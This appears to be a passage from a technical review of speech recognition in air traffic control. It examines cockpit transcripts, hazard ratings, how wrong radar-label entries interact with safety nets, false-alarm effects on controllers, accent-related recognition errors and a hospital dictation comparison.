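A misrecognised value is harder to deal with. In the experiment, the controller told the pilot that the descent was cancelled. When a transcript shows 5,000 feet after a controller has said 4,000, nobody tells the crew that the text is wrong, and their only evidence of the error is their memory of a call that lasted a few seconds. The pilots' correct response to an explicit cancellation doesn't show that they would trust that memory over the text.

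### Pilots with English as a second language

Transcripts seem most likely to help pilots who find spoken English difficult. Cummings (2013), in *Comparison of Voice and Text ATC Communications in the Cockpit*, tested this at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida with 20 pilots who spoke only English and 20 who had learned it as a second language. While flying en-route and approach manoeuvres, the pilots responded to 20 recorded messages from real air traffic control, some as sound alone and others as sound with text. Cummings measured how quickly and accurately they read the messages back.

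Both groups did significantly better with sound and text together, and the groups did not differ significantly. The thesis therefore supports transcripts for pilots in general but doesn't show that they help second-language speakers more. Kratchounova saw the same pattern in her experiment with 34 pilots, 13 of whom had English as a second language. Both native and second-language speakers thought the second-language speakers benefited most, but the two groups' readback scores improved similarly.

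Both researchers studied pilots at an American aviation university, who need good English to follow their training. Crews who struggle with English might gain more from a transcript, but they might also be less able to notice its errors, because a pilot who did not understand the call has little to compare with the text.

This problem would be greater if software also translated the calls. Bajaj and Majumdar (2014), in *Aviation Safety*, propose combining speech recognition with machine translation in the cockpit and the control room. One problem they describe is that pilots approaching a foreign airport may hear controllers talk to other aircraft in a local language and not know what those aircraft are doing. A translation could tell them, but a crew that does not speak the language could check it only against the traffic it can see on its displays or out of the window.

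### Text as message and text as copy

The data link experiments apply to transcripts where the result depends on reading and remembering. Text stays on the display, so a pilot can look up a frequency a minute later instead of asking for it or relying on a scribbled note. Helleberg and Wickens's results on short glances and fewer readback errors should therefore carry over to correct transcripts. If a transcript is wrong, the false value stays on the screen while the pilot's memory of the spoken value fades, so the pilot is even less likely to notice the error a minute later than at the time of the call.

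The data link results on speech and text together are harder to apply to transcribed radio calls, although both combinations are usually called redundant information. With data link, the synthetic voice is generated from the text, so the two always agree, whether or not the message is right. With a radio call, the pilot and the software process the same voice separately and can reach different results. A difference means that at least one of them is wrong. Transcripts may therefore have a safety benefit that the data link studies could not measure, but pilots get it only if they compare the text with what they heard.

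The accuracy scores do not apply to faulty transcripts. In the experiments by Kratchounova and by Helleberg and Wickens, a pilot with the text in view could get a perfect score by reading it out. This measure is fair if the text matches the instruction. If the text contained an error, a pilot who read it out would give the wrong readback, and one who ignored it and relied on memory might do better.

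None of these experiments varied the accuracy of the text. The closest result comes from a 1996 experiment by Logsdon, which Lennertz and colleagues describe. Pilots received data link clearances, some of which made no sense, such as an instruction to climb to a level below their present altitude. They accepted the faulty ones more often when they could load the clearance into the aircraft's flight management computer automatically than when they had to type it in.

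Typing probably made the pilots read each value. Logsdon's result fits research on automation bias and suggests that crews would be more exposed to transcript errors if they could send a transcript to the aircraft's computer by pressing a button. However, pilots could detect the errors in Logsdon's experiment by comparing the text with their altimeter, and this check would not reveal a wrong but believable level.

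### Doubts that the text settles

The crew may have misheard the call before the text appears, so a transcript can correct the crew as well as mislead it. The table below shows what happens if a controller clears an aircraft to 4,000 feet and the crew always follows the text.

| Crew heard | Text shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | Correct readback |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | Correct readback, because the text corrects a mishearing |
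| 4,000 | 5,000 | Wrong readback, although the crew heard correctly |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | Wrong readback, and the text seems to confirm it |
| Unclear | 4,000 | Correct readback without a further call |
| Unclear | 5,000 | Wrong readback where the crew would otherwise have asked |

How often the text helps depends on how accurate it is compared with the crew's hearing. Suppose a crew mishears 2% of 1,000 clearances, the software gets 3% wrong, and the errors are independent. Only the crew would be wrong in about 19 cases, only the text in about 29, and both in fewer than one. When the two disagree, the text would be right about 40% of the time. A crew that always followed its own hearing would read back 20 wrong values, compared with 30 for a crew that always followed the text.

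A crew that always compares what it heard with the transcript, and asks the controller whenever they differ, would make at most one error. It would have to ask about 49 times, or once in 20 clearances. If the software got only 1% wrong, a crew that followed the text without asking would cut its errors from 20 to ten. Asking would still be better, with about 30 requests and almost no errors. It works well because the controller gave the instruction, while the crew and the software each have only a version of it.

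Kratchounova lists as an advantage of transcripts that pilots can verify a clearance without asking the controller to "say again". This helps on a crowded frequency, where each request and its answer take up time that other crews need. But it also removes a check, because when a pilot asks for a repeat, the controller learns that the call was unclear and can repeat it more slowly. A pilot who is unsure of the altitude and reads "five thousand" from the screen will probably sound as certain as one who heard it properly. If the transcript is wrong, the controller has to catch the error in the hearback without any hesitation in the pilot's voice to warn them.

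As with readback alarms, human and software errors are related because noise affects both. A pilot who thinks the controller may have said "five thousand" and then sees 5,000 on the display may take this as independent confirmation, even though both versions come from the same bad signal.

In an airline cockpit, two pilots usually hear the call, so one can question what the other understood. If both read the transcript before they speak, the second pilot's opinion is no longer independent. Crew procedures would therefore have to set the order in which pilots listen, compare and read.

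The experiments do not show whether pilots with a transcript would still query controllers when they should. Kratchounova did not allow queries. In the Cessna study, Lennertz and colleagues found no difference between the two displays in the number of queries pilots made to controllers, but the pilots had correct text on both flights.

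## Safety analyses of an uncorrected error and of a false alarm

Careful hearback, manual corrections and crew queries catch errors early, but safety analysts must also work out what happens to the aircraft when these checks fail. European rules require this analysis before a provider brings a new system into the control room, and the provider must show that operations will be at least as safe as before.

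### How a hazard analysis works

A hazard is a failure that could lead to an unsafe situation, such as a cleared level appearing in the wrong aircraft's label. The European method has five steps:

1. Controllers and engineers walk through each use of the system and note where something could go wrong.
2. They describe how each hazard would affect controllers and aircraft, allowing for existing protections such as the hearback.
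3. They put the hazard in a severity class according to that effect.
4. The class sets how often the hazard may occur.
5. Engineers trace each hazard back to its causes, examine the effects of each component failure and write requirements for the design.

Accidents (class 1) are limited to one in a billion flight hours, serious incidents (class 2) to one in a million, major incidents (class 3) to one in 100,000 and significant incidents (class 4) to one in 1,000. Class 5, "no immediate effect on safety", has no limit. The choice between class 4 and class 5 therefore determines whether the software has to meet a numerical safety target.

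### Eight hazards and one rating

*Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to approach and en-route control. It covered four uses of speech recognition: highlighting an aircraft when its pilot calls, highlighting it when the controller calls it, listing recognised commands in a separate window, and pre-filling the radar label. Three controllers rated the hazards in a workshop with system designers and safety experts. The table below summarises the findings.

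| Hazard | Expected effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Output appears late | Controller concentrates on one flight until the entry appears | Switch speech support off |
| No highlight when a pilot calls | Controller searches the screen | Same search as today |
| No highlight when the controller calls | Negligible, because the controller is already looking at the aircraft | Same as today |
| Wrong aircraft highlighted when a pilot calls | Controller may give the clearance to the wrong aircraft | Readback and hearback, planning controller, no highlight when confidence is low |
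| Wrong aircraft highlighted when the controller calls | Negligible, for the same reason as a missing highlight | No highlight when confidence is low |
| Command missing | More workload | Manual entry |
| Wrong command shown | Controller has to notice and correct it | Manual correction |
| Command entered for the wrong aircraft | Another flight's label is wrong | Controller's correction, then safety nets |

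The workshop put all eight hazards in class 5, so none had a numerical safety target. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues based their requirements on what controllers need for their work. For controllers' commands, they set the same limits as the 2019 trial, with more than 85% recognised and fewer than 2.5% wrong. For pilots, the limits are 75% and 5%. A callsign should reach the display within a second of the end of the call, and 99.9% of the other outputs within two seconds. Controllers must be able to correct or reject an entry and to switch off the software.

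The class 5 ratings are open to question. *FHA Chapter 3 Examples*, a set of sample hazard tables from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, puts a visibly corrupted message between control centres in class 4, although the only effect it lists is a slight increase in workload. The workshop expected similar increases from several speech recognition hazards but put them in class 5. The two groups may have defined the classes differently, but the comparison shows how much the ratings depend on judgement.

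By a rough calculation from the callsign error rate in the Vienna trial, about 30 commands would have gone to the wrong aircraft in 14 hours of supported traffic. If each arrival spent 20 minutes in the sector, those hours contained about 170 flight hours, so the hazard would have occurred about once in six flight hours. The class 4 limit is once in 1,000 flight hours. Even if controllers had corrected nine out of ten of these entries at once, the rate would still have been far above the limit.

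The comparison with today's operations is also weak when the software highlights the wrong aircraft as a pilot calls, which may lead the controller to give that aircraft a clearance meant for another. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues regard this as not significantly different from a controller typing a clearance into the wrong label today. But unlike a wrong label entry, a clearance spoken to the wrong aircraft moves that aircraft unless someone notices the mistake. One of the listed protections, the planning controller, is also missing when one person works a sector alone, as in both simulations that supplied the evidence.

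### The simulation evidence

The Spanish provider ENAIRE, the equipment maker Indra and the research centre CRIDA tested the highlighting in November 2021. Two controllers handled simulated night traffic in the Madrid area. The software highlighted an aircraft only if it had recognised the complete callsign and found it in the flight plans. It never highlighted the wrong aircraft, but it found only 84% of the callsigns that controllers spoke and 67% of those that simulation pilots spoke.

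In recordings of real traffic, the figure for pilots was 49%, so a controller would have had to search the screen for about half of the callers. The software correctly found 77 pilot callsigns in these recordings, and a sample this small could easily contain no wrong ones even if the true error rate were 2% or 3%. The controllers also said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight in return for more correct ones. If designers follow this advice, wrong highlights will become more common, and they are the only highlighting error that can lead to a clearance for the wrong aircraft.

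The evidence on filled labels comes from the Vienna trial. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues report that 219 of 6,400 commands (3.4%) remained wrong or missing with speech support, against 617 of 6,320 without it. They give the second figure as 11.6%, but 617 of 6,320 is 9.8%. Either percentage favours speech support, as does the revised count by Ahrenhold and colleagues. Controllers also thought they were less likely to forget something important with speech support.

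The software's rate of wrong commands was 2.4% for commands that appear in the label, just under the 2.5% limit. For all commands it was 2.8%, above the limit.

From these results, Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues conclude that speech recognition does not increase safety risks and is ready for industrialisation. The simulations support part of this conclusion, because they show that label errors become rarer. The workshop judged whether the remaining errors are harmless, and neither simulation tested that judgement.

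### The failure analysis for the Frankfurt apron

The developers of the Frankfurt apron system used a related method called failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, which starts from the ways software can go wrong and works towards the consequences. According to the version of the study in Helmke and Ohneiser's collection, the developers first planned to sort commands by how critical they were and how well the software recognised them. Controllers would have had to approve the critical ones before they took effect.

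The analysts listed failures of function, timing, sequence and data handling, and checked each against 26 common causes. They then scored each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effects would be, how probable it was and how hard it would be to detect in time. They combined the scores into a risk priority number, which is normally the product of the three. For example, a fault with a severity of 5, a probability of 4 and a detection score of 2 (almost always noticed) has a risk number of 40. If controllers stop looking for the fault and the detection score rises to 8, the risk number becomes 160, even though the software is no worse.

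The analysis found that the system did not need to treat well and badly recognised commands separately. The remaining risks were too many disruptive errors, results controllers could not see, errors they could not correct, and overconfidence or complacency. According to *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, better recognition, visible symbols and correction buttons address the first three. For overconfidence, the developers proposed only to examine what could happen if controllers left errors uncorrected.

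The controllers in the trial said that the errors were few and could not have put them in critical situations. If uncorrected errors do no harm, neither does overconfidence, but only as long as no other function uses the entries. The trial left out warnings that would use them.

### Where safety nets get their data

Some safety nets use only data from radar or from the aircraft, while others also use the label. According to SKYbrary's *Cleared Level Adherence Monitoring (CLAM)* (2025), cleared-level monitoring warns the controller when the level from the aircraft's transponder differs from the cleared level the controller entered. Short-term conflict alert warns when two aircraft are about to come too close. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Short Term Conflict Alert* (2017) let providers base this alert on the aircraft's movements alone, or add the cleared level from the label or the selected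 level, which is the level the crew has set for the aircraft to fly to.

| Safety net | Data it uses | Effect of a wrong cleared level in the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared-level monitoring | Transponder level and label | False warning or no warning |
| Conflict alert without cleared levels | Radar tracks | None |
| Conflict alert with cleared levels | Radar tracks and label | Depends on the positions and movements of the aircraft |
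| Conflict alert with selected levels | Radar tracks and levels sent by the aircraft | None |
| Airborne collision avoidance | Signals exchanged between aircraft | None |

Conflict alert software that doesn't use cleared levels warns of every climb that would end in a conflict if the aircraft did not level off, including many in which it levels off correctly. Software that uses them warns early of traffic at an aircraft's cleared level, but if the aircraft flies through that level (a "level bust"), the alert comes only when this happens. Tools that predict conflicts several minutes ahead also need to know where each aircraft will level off, so a wrong label can mislead them if they take the level from there.

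### One wrong level followed through the system

Suppose aircraft A is climbing and aircraft B is crossing above it at flight level 210 (about 21,000 feet). The controller clears A to flight level 200. The software enters 210 in A's label, and the controller doesn't notice.

If A's crew heard the clearance correctly, A stops at 200, 1,000 feet below B. A conflict alert that uses the label may still sound, because it predicts that A will climb to B's level. Cleared-level monitoring may stay silent, because A never passes 210. If A had been descending to 200, it would have passed through 210 and set off a level warning for a correct manoeuvre. The false warning would at least show the controller that the label was wrong. A controller who clicked 210 by mistake would cause the same effects, so automatic entry is no worse than manual entry here.

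The outcome is different if the crew also mishears the clearance as 210 and reads it back, and the controller misses the error. With the correct 200 in the label, cleared-level monitoring would warn soon after A passed that level. The level-bust action plan of the European air traffic management programme (EATM) defines a level bust as a deviation of more than 300 feet. At a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, A would cover those 300 feet in 12 seconds and be 28 seconds from B's level. With 210 in the label, A's level would match the label and there would be no warning.

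The same recognition error would also disable two other checks that might have caught the crew's mistake. Some systems can compare the selected level with the label, but both would show 210. An automatic readback alarm would compare the pilot's 210 with the controller's instruction, wrongly transcribed as 210, and find no mismatch.

The conflict alert would still work. A version that uses only radar data would be unaffected, and one that uses the label would sound earlier than with a correct label, because A is really going to 210. But a conflict alert needs a second aircraft, so without B, A would fly at the wrong level with no warning until other traffic came near.

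Two such errors will rarely coincide. If one level entry in 500 is wrong and stays uncorrected, and the controller misses a wrong readback in one clearance in 200, both will happen in about one clearance in 100,000, and they would also have to produce the same wrong number. At the pace of the Vienna trial, a controller would give 100,000 level clearances in about 700 hours. But as with readback alarms, one bad signal can cause both errors, so they may coincide more often than this.

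With automatic entry, a slip of the tongue can prevent the level warning more easily, because no recognition error is needed. If the controller means 200 but says 210, the software correctly enters 210 and the crew climbs to it. A controller working by hand would probably have entered the intended 200, and cleared-level monitoring would have warned when the aircraft passed that level.

A wrong label can do more harm when another controller takes over the flight. Suppose aircraft A is cleared to 200 but its label shows 210. If A is climbing, the new controller may only keep 210 free unnecessarily. If A is descending, the new controller, who did not hear the clearance, may expect it to stop at 210 and clear aircraft C to climb to 200. Both aircraft would then be heading for the same level, with each crew following its clearance correctly.

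A conflict alert that uses the labels would assume that A was going to 210 and C to 200, a safe distance apart, and might not sound until A passed 210. Cleared-level monitoring would also warn only then. A radar-only alert could sound sooner because it would project A's descent beyond 210, and the selected level would show that A was going to 200. Crews normally state their cleared level when they first call a new controller, which is the best chance to catch the error early. These checks would all work the same way if the previous controller had clicked 210 by mistake.

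### A command for the wrong aircraft and a missing entry

Suppose a controller clears aircraft A, cruising at flight level 280, to descend to 200, and the software enters 200 for aircraft C, which is cruising at 240. When A starts down, cleared-level monitoring warns that it has left 280, although its crew is following the clearance. C stays at 240 with 200 in its label. Whether this produces a warning depends on how long the system waits for a descent to begin. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues expect safety nets to detect the discrepancy soon. In this example the safety nets probably would, although the first warning would be about A, whose label was never updated.

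This protection fails if C's crew makes the same mistake as the software, which is most likely when A and C have similar callsigns. C then descends to 200 and A stays at 280, as their labels show, so the controller can notice the error only from the callsign in the readback or from seeing the wrong label change. A controller entering the level by hand would probably have entered 200 for A, and cleared-level monitoring would have warned when C left 240. However, similar callsigns can also lead a controller to click the wrong label. A conflict alert that uses selected levels does not depend on either label, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking lists an instruction copied by a different aircraft among the mistakes it can detect.

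Controllers usually discover a missing entry sooner. If the controller clears A to 200 but its label still shows 280, the level warning comes when A leaves 280. If A was already descending to 240 when the controller cleared it to 200, the warning comes only after A passes 240, and a controller who takes over before then sees the old level. Manual entry has the same weakness. In the Vienna trial, controllers left more level entries missing without speech support than with it, so automatic entry should reduce false level warnings from this cause.

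Missing entries are more serious at airports, where some alerts compare one clearance with another. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) on airport safety nets describes an alert for conflicting clearances that uses the clearances the controller has entered. Suppose a tower controller clears one aircraft to land and another to enter the same runway. If the software misses either clearance, the alert cannot detect the conflict. The same happens when a controller forgets to enter a clearance by hand. The Frankfurt controller who thought a false alarm was the worst possible result had not considered this case.

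### What a false alarm costs

A false readback alarm sounds if, for example, the crew correctly repeats "flight level two zero zero" but the software transcribes 210. A controller who is certain of having heard 200 loses only the time needed to dismiss the alarm, but one who isn't certain has to ask the crew to confirm the level, which takes about another nine seconds. In that time, an aircraft flying at 220 knots while it waits for a turn instruction travels one kilometre.

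According to Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues, speech occupied the radio for 70% of the time in heavy Vienna traffic. The readback detector described earlier raised 49 false alarms in 1,000 exchanges. If the controller asked for confirmation after each one, this would take up about 11% of the remaining free time. The crew can also hear alarms over the radio. EUROCONTROL warns that continuous conflict alarms may overlap with a controller's instructions and startle and confuse the crew.

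Wrong labels can also cause false conflict alerts. In the earlier example, A is climbing to 200, below B, but its label shows 210. An alert that uses the label warns of a conflict that will not happen. The controller may tell A to stop its climb early or turn B away, which adds radio calls and an unnecessary manoeuvre. The wrong label may also lead the controller to believe the spoken clearance was 210.

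This kind of false alarm has some value, because a controller who checks with the crew finds the label error, but it also lowers confidence in an alert meant for emergencies. EUROCONTROL considers conflict alert effective only if nuisance alerts stay below an acceptable threshold. Airborne collision avoidance is unaffected by label errors, but the SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that it can give false alerts when an aircraft levels off correctly near another aircraft's level.

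### Do safety nets make label errors harmless?

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues rely on safety nets to keep a command in the wrong label from affecting traffic. This is reasonable when crews fly correctly, because the mismatch between the label and the aircraft's movement exposes the error. It is much less reasonable when a crew has also made a mistake, because the label is part of the evidence that should expose that mistake.

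The remaining safety nets are a last defence. EUROCONTROL requires a policy under which conflict alert serves only to enhance safety, and providers must ignore its presence when they calculate how much traffic a sector can handle. A provider that accepted some label errors because it expected conflict alert to catch their effects would come close to breaking this policy.

Speech recognition may also make other functions more dependent on labels. EUROCONTROL advises providers to use cleared levels in conflict alerts only if controllers have to enter them systematically for other purposes. Speech recognition makes systematic entry much easier, so more providers could add cleared levels to their alerts. There would then be fewer label errors, but each could affect more functions. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that combining speech recognition with other safety tools may require a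 detailed assessment of how they interact. Their comparison of work with and without speech recognition did not provide one.

They also recommend comparing labels with data sent by the aircraft, such as checking the level entered in the label against the level the crew selected. EUROCONTROL notes that a system can show the controller any inconsistency. The check would reveal a wrong label soon after the crew set the correct level, often before the aircraft had moved far. It could not reveal an error that the crew and the software had both made, or a controller's slip of the tongue that both had followed correctly.

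## Evidence from operational recordings and systems in service

The safety analyses took most of their evidence from simulators, where the sound is clean and one person speaks for many crews. In the preface to their collection, Helmke and Ohneiser write that most results on speech recognition in air traffic control still come from the laboratory. Researchers have also run the software on recordings of live traffic, but nobody used the output to control traffic. These tests therefore measure how well the software recognizes speech, not how well people check its transcripts.

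### Callsigns in live traffic

García and colleagues describe the Madrid test of callsign highlighting in the same collection. The test began with a simulation in which professional pilots with Spanish accents played the crews. The researchers then ran the software on 449 transmissions recorded in 2019 in three Madrid sectors, one of them largely over the ocean with weaker radio coverage. The recorded crews flew for 29 airlines from 18 countries.

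In the recordings, the software found 87% of the callsigns in controllers' calls, three points more than in the simulation. It found only 49% of those in crews' calls, down from 67% in the simulation, which García and colleagues attribute to noisier sound and more varied accents. The software was also trained on about 90,000 transcribed controller calls but only 14,000 crew calls.

A highlight helps most when a crew calls unexpectedly, to check in or to request something. The software found 58.5% of the callsigns in these calls, compared with about 42% in the crews' other transmissions. García and colleagues note that crews speak louder, more slowly and more clearly when they want a controller's attention. But these calls begin with the callsign, and in the simulation the highlight appeared about three seconds after a call started. The controllers found this too slow. When the callsign came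 at the end of the call, the highlight took 0.9 seconds, which they considered adequate.

Other systems have done better on live speech. *Early Callsign Highlighting using Automatic Speech Recognition* reports a callsign recognition rate of 93.8% for both controllers and pilots in the London approach area, or 82.7% without surveillance data. At Tangier airport in Morocco, Kasttet and colleagues found the callsign in up to 96% of controllers' messages and 90% of pilots' messages. Their software got about 20% of the words wrong, but it matched the faulty text to the closest callsign being broadcast by nearby aircraft.

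Part of the difference comes from a design choice. The Madrid software accepted only complete callsigns because ENAIRE preferred a missing highlight to a wrong one. Choosing the closest match identifies the aircraft in many unclear calls, but it can also highlight the wrong aircraft when two callsigns are similar.

### Trust learned in the simulator

In the simulation, the Madrid controllers said the recognition rates were too low for them to trust and use the tool fully, and their ratings of situational awareness rose only from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 6. They would probably notice the lower recognition rate in live traffic within a few dozen calls, because a crew would speak and the tool would highlight no aircraft. Any excess trust formed in the simulator would therefore not last long.

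Readback alarms do not reveal their failures in this way. If an alarm had to recognise the callsign in both the clearance and the readback before comparing them, it would compare about 56% of exchanges in the simulation and 43% in live traffic, assuming the Madrid rates and independent failures. In the rest, it would stay silent even if the readback was wrong, and the controller could not distinguish this from the silence after a check that found no error. An alarm that paired consecutive transmissions would cover more exchanges, but it could pair the wrong ones on a busy frequency.

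The effect on safety depends on how far controllers have stopped listening for errors. In the earlier example, controllers noticed 15 of 20 wrong readbacks by ear, and the detector found 16. If detection fell in live traffic by the same proportion as crew recognition did in Madrid, the detector would find about 12, with no indication on the screen that it had become less reliable. Controllers who had learned in the simulator to leave the checking to the detector would then miss about eight errors, compared with five if they had never had it.

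Pre-filled labels should be less affected because they depend on the controller's own voice, which reaches the software directly from the headset. Callsigns spoken by the Madrid controllers were recognised about equally well in both settings, but the comparison did not cover commands and values, which a label also needs.

The Madrid controllers thought highlights of their own calls could also help people who need to follow a colleague's work, such as a controller about to take over a shift, a trainee or a supervisor. These people did not choose the instruction, so, like simulation pilots, they could check a highlight only against what they heard.

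### Errors that follow the speaker

An average recognition rate hides large differences between speakers. The following table shows how many callsigns from each of seven airlines the software recognised in the Madrid recordings.

| Airline | Spoken by controllers | Spoken by the airline's crews |
|---|---|---|
| Iberia | 8 of 8 | 11 of 11 |
| Air Nostrum | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Thomson | 13 of 14 | 12 of 18 |
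| Ryanair | 17 of 18 | 11 of 23 |
| TAP Portugal | 7 of 7 | 4 of 11 |
| Emirates | 11 of 11 | 4 of 14 |
| Aegean | 6 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The numbers are small, but the errors seem to have different causes. The software recognised every Emirates callsign that a controller spoke, so it could transcribe the airline's name, and its failures with Emirates crews probably came from accents or radio quality. It had trouble with Aegean callsigns from both controllers and pilots, which García and colleagues attribute to too few examples in the training data. Some errors were also tied to particular words. In the simulation, the software usually transcribed "triple seven" as 37, so a flight with this number would not be highlighted on most calls.

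Accents can have a much larger effect when software is used in another part of the world. In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's Whisper, a general-purpose speech recogniser, on 37 hours of Southeast Asian radio speech for Singapore's air force. The adapted model got 9.8% of the words wrong on other recordings from the same collection, compared with 55% for the best model that others had adapted to air traffic control elsewhere. Wee and colleagues' own models got between 41% and 57% of the words wrong on two collections from other regions.

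This gap reflects differences in local place names, phraseology and radio noise as well as accent. The rival model was also trained on only about two hours of air traffic recordings. But a crew or controller using the software would encounter all these differences together. Chen and colleagues, who compared American and European radio speech, likewise conclude that models built for one region would probably not work well in the other.

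Even the locally adapted model's output would need a lot of checking. If word errors were independent, a 9.8% error rate would put at least one error in about 64% of ten-word calls, although many of these errors would be harmless.

A controller checking transcripts can find more errors if the errors are concentrated in a few speakers and the controller knows who they are. Suppose the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 clearances. If the errors are random, a controller who carefully checks 100 clearances will find about five. If 41 of the errors are in 100 clearances involving speakers whom the software transcribes poorly, a controller who knows which speakers these are can find all 41 by checking those 100.

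Controllers can learn where the software fails most easily when its errors are visible, as missing highlights are. A controller could notice within a shift that the software rarely recognises a certain airline's crews. Learning that a readback alarm misses those crews' errors is harder, because the controller would have to catch the errors independently.

Controllers' experience with their own speech can also mislead them. In the Vienna trial, the software recognised some controllers' speech much more accurately than others'. A controller whose speech produces few recognition errors learns to trust the resulting labels, but that trust is less justified for labels left at a shift change by a colleague with a higher error rate. A label in its normal colour doesn't show whose speech produced it.

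Crews would have a similar problem with transcription software that works well at their home airport. After a long flight, they may reach a region where the software was not trained on the controllers' speech and where the place names and accents are unfamiliar to the crew too. If more than half the words were wrong, the text would look like nonsense and the crew would probably ignore it. A transcript with fewer errors could be more dangerous if it kept the normal phrasing but changed a number.

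### False conflict alerts in live control rooms

The best field evidence on how controllers respond to warnings that are often wrong comes from conflict alerts, since recordings of speech do not show this. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined whether frequent false alerts made controllers at US en-route centres ignore true ones, known as the cry-wolf effect. The study analysed radar tracks and alert data for 495 alerts, of which 45% were false. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58%.

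Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones. Controllers there were not slower to respond either. If the false alerts had dulled controllers' responses, these centres should have had more unanswered true alerts or slower responses. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), the conference version of the study, covers 497 alerts at five facilities and adds that facilities with more false alerts did not have more cases in which aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

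Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded rather than waiting for it. When the conflict was hard to visualise from the aircraft's paths, they relied more on the alert system and complied less with it, which is less reassuring.

A lack of response is hard to interpret in such data. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined at en-route, approach and tower facilities, and that many alerts were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used the length of alerts and the timing of responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route control and 44% in terminal control were nuisances. A controller who looks at such an alert, sees that the aircraft are safe and rightly does nothing looks the same in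 the radar data as one who ignores the alert.

*ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review for the FAA, attributes the absence of a cry-wolf effect to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with their task. Rice also worked on the field study. The review points out that if a controller solves a conflict before the alert sounds, the alert counts as false. Controllers who plan well ahead would therefore raise their centre's share of false alerts. A comparison between centres could then miss some of the harm from false alerts, because the controllers with the most false alerts would also be the most attentive. With only five facilities, the researchers could not easily have separated these effects.

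The result is only partly reassuring for designers of readback alarms. Controllers can see two aircraft approaching each other and act before an alert, but they can't see a wrong readback coming. Wrong readbacks are more like the conflicts that were hard to visualise, where controllers complied less. Also, 75% of the alarms from the readback detector in the earlier example are false, a higher share than at any centre in the field study.

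Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, asked three experienced controllers to review all 315 short-term conflict alerts that one system recorded in West African upper airspace between January and November 2023. The controllers judged 313 of them false. In 229 cases, the system had failed to merge two position signals from one aircraft and issued an alert as if the aircraft were in conflict with itself.

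In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 said they analysed such alerts before acknowledging them, and seven said they suppressed them because there were so many. Nineteen reported a higher workload and ten reported poorer situation awareness. Yet the system produced less than one alert a day on average. A high share of false alerts may therefore lead controllers to dismiss alerts even when there are few of them. A readback alarm with a false alarm every three minutes would be a much greater nuisance.

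These answers are the controllers' own accounts of what they did, and Diack and colleagues report no incidents involving a false or missed alert. The controllers also had other warning functions, which worked accurately and helped them anticipate conflicts. Other industries have had worse results. Ruskin and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas alarm was inhibited for a year before the disaster so that false alarms would not disturb the crew at night.

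### Systems in service

Speech recognition has been used to analyse recordings for longer than it has been used on controllers' screens. ENAIRE and CRIDA developed the basis of the Madrid software to estimate controllers' workload from past radio calls. MITRE, an American research organisation that works for the FAA, has developed tools for searching radio calls to find ways to improve safety and efficiency.

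In this kind of analysis, a wrong altitude in one transcript slightly changes a statistic, and no controller has to catch it within seconds. Experience with archives is therefore weak evidence of how people check live output. The recordings could still provide a baseline for readback alarms, because they contain both the pilots' mistakes and the controllers' corrections, but not for pre-filled labels, which controllers correct with a mouse click that the audio doesn't capture.

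Speech recognition for controllers was still about to enter operations in 2025, so there has been little time to observe how checking of transcripts changes over the years. Hospitals have used dictation software for much longer. In *The Lack of Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vase (2025) studied a public hospital in Denmark that had used it for more than a decade. She spent three months in 2022 observing three clinicians who had each been training the software with corrections for over five years.

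The clinicians dictated patient notes, which appeared as text while they spoke. They corrected wrong words and marked them as errors. Medical secretaries checked the marked errors and sent them to the supplier, who used them to improve the software. In the 220 notes Vase collected, the clinicians had corrected 5.4%, 5.8% and 7.5% of the words, or about 48 to 71 corrections per shift, so the software still needed frequent correction after five years.

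The hospital's official recognition rate was above 95%, but it partly depended on how much users corrected. Each user's rate started at 100% and fell with every correction, so a clinician who corrected nothing had a perfect score. One secretary told Vase that a physician with a rate of 97% might just not correct much. Vase's own error rates also count only the errors that clinicians corrected, so the true rates may have been higher.

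Clinicians could not see their own recognition rates and did not know whether their corrections were improving the software. A technical fault had made one clinician's official rate unavailable for over a year without his knowledge. After years of use, clinicians had come to treat faults as normal, and when the program froze or displayed an error message, they often closed the message or restarted the computer and carried on.

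Dictation resembles pre-filled labels in several ways. In both, the speaker checks the text while busy with more urgent work, and colleagues later rely on it. Accuracy differs between speakers, and the software depends on users' corrections to improve.

A clinician can reread a note before finishing it, while the Vienna controllers had ten seconds before a value became valid. The note is the lasting record of the clinician's findings, so a wrong word can mislead the next doctor. A radar label is a copy of an instruction that the crew has already heard, and a wrong value may show up when the aircraft moves. Labels also contain a few values in fixed places, which are quicker to check than paragraphs of medical text. The Danish study had only three clinicians, so it cannot provide an error rate for controllers, but its official measure would have the same problem in a control room.

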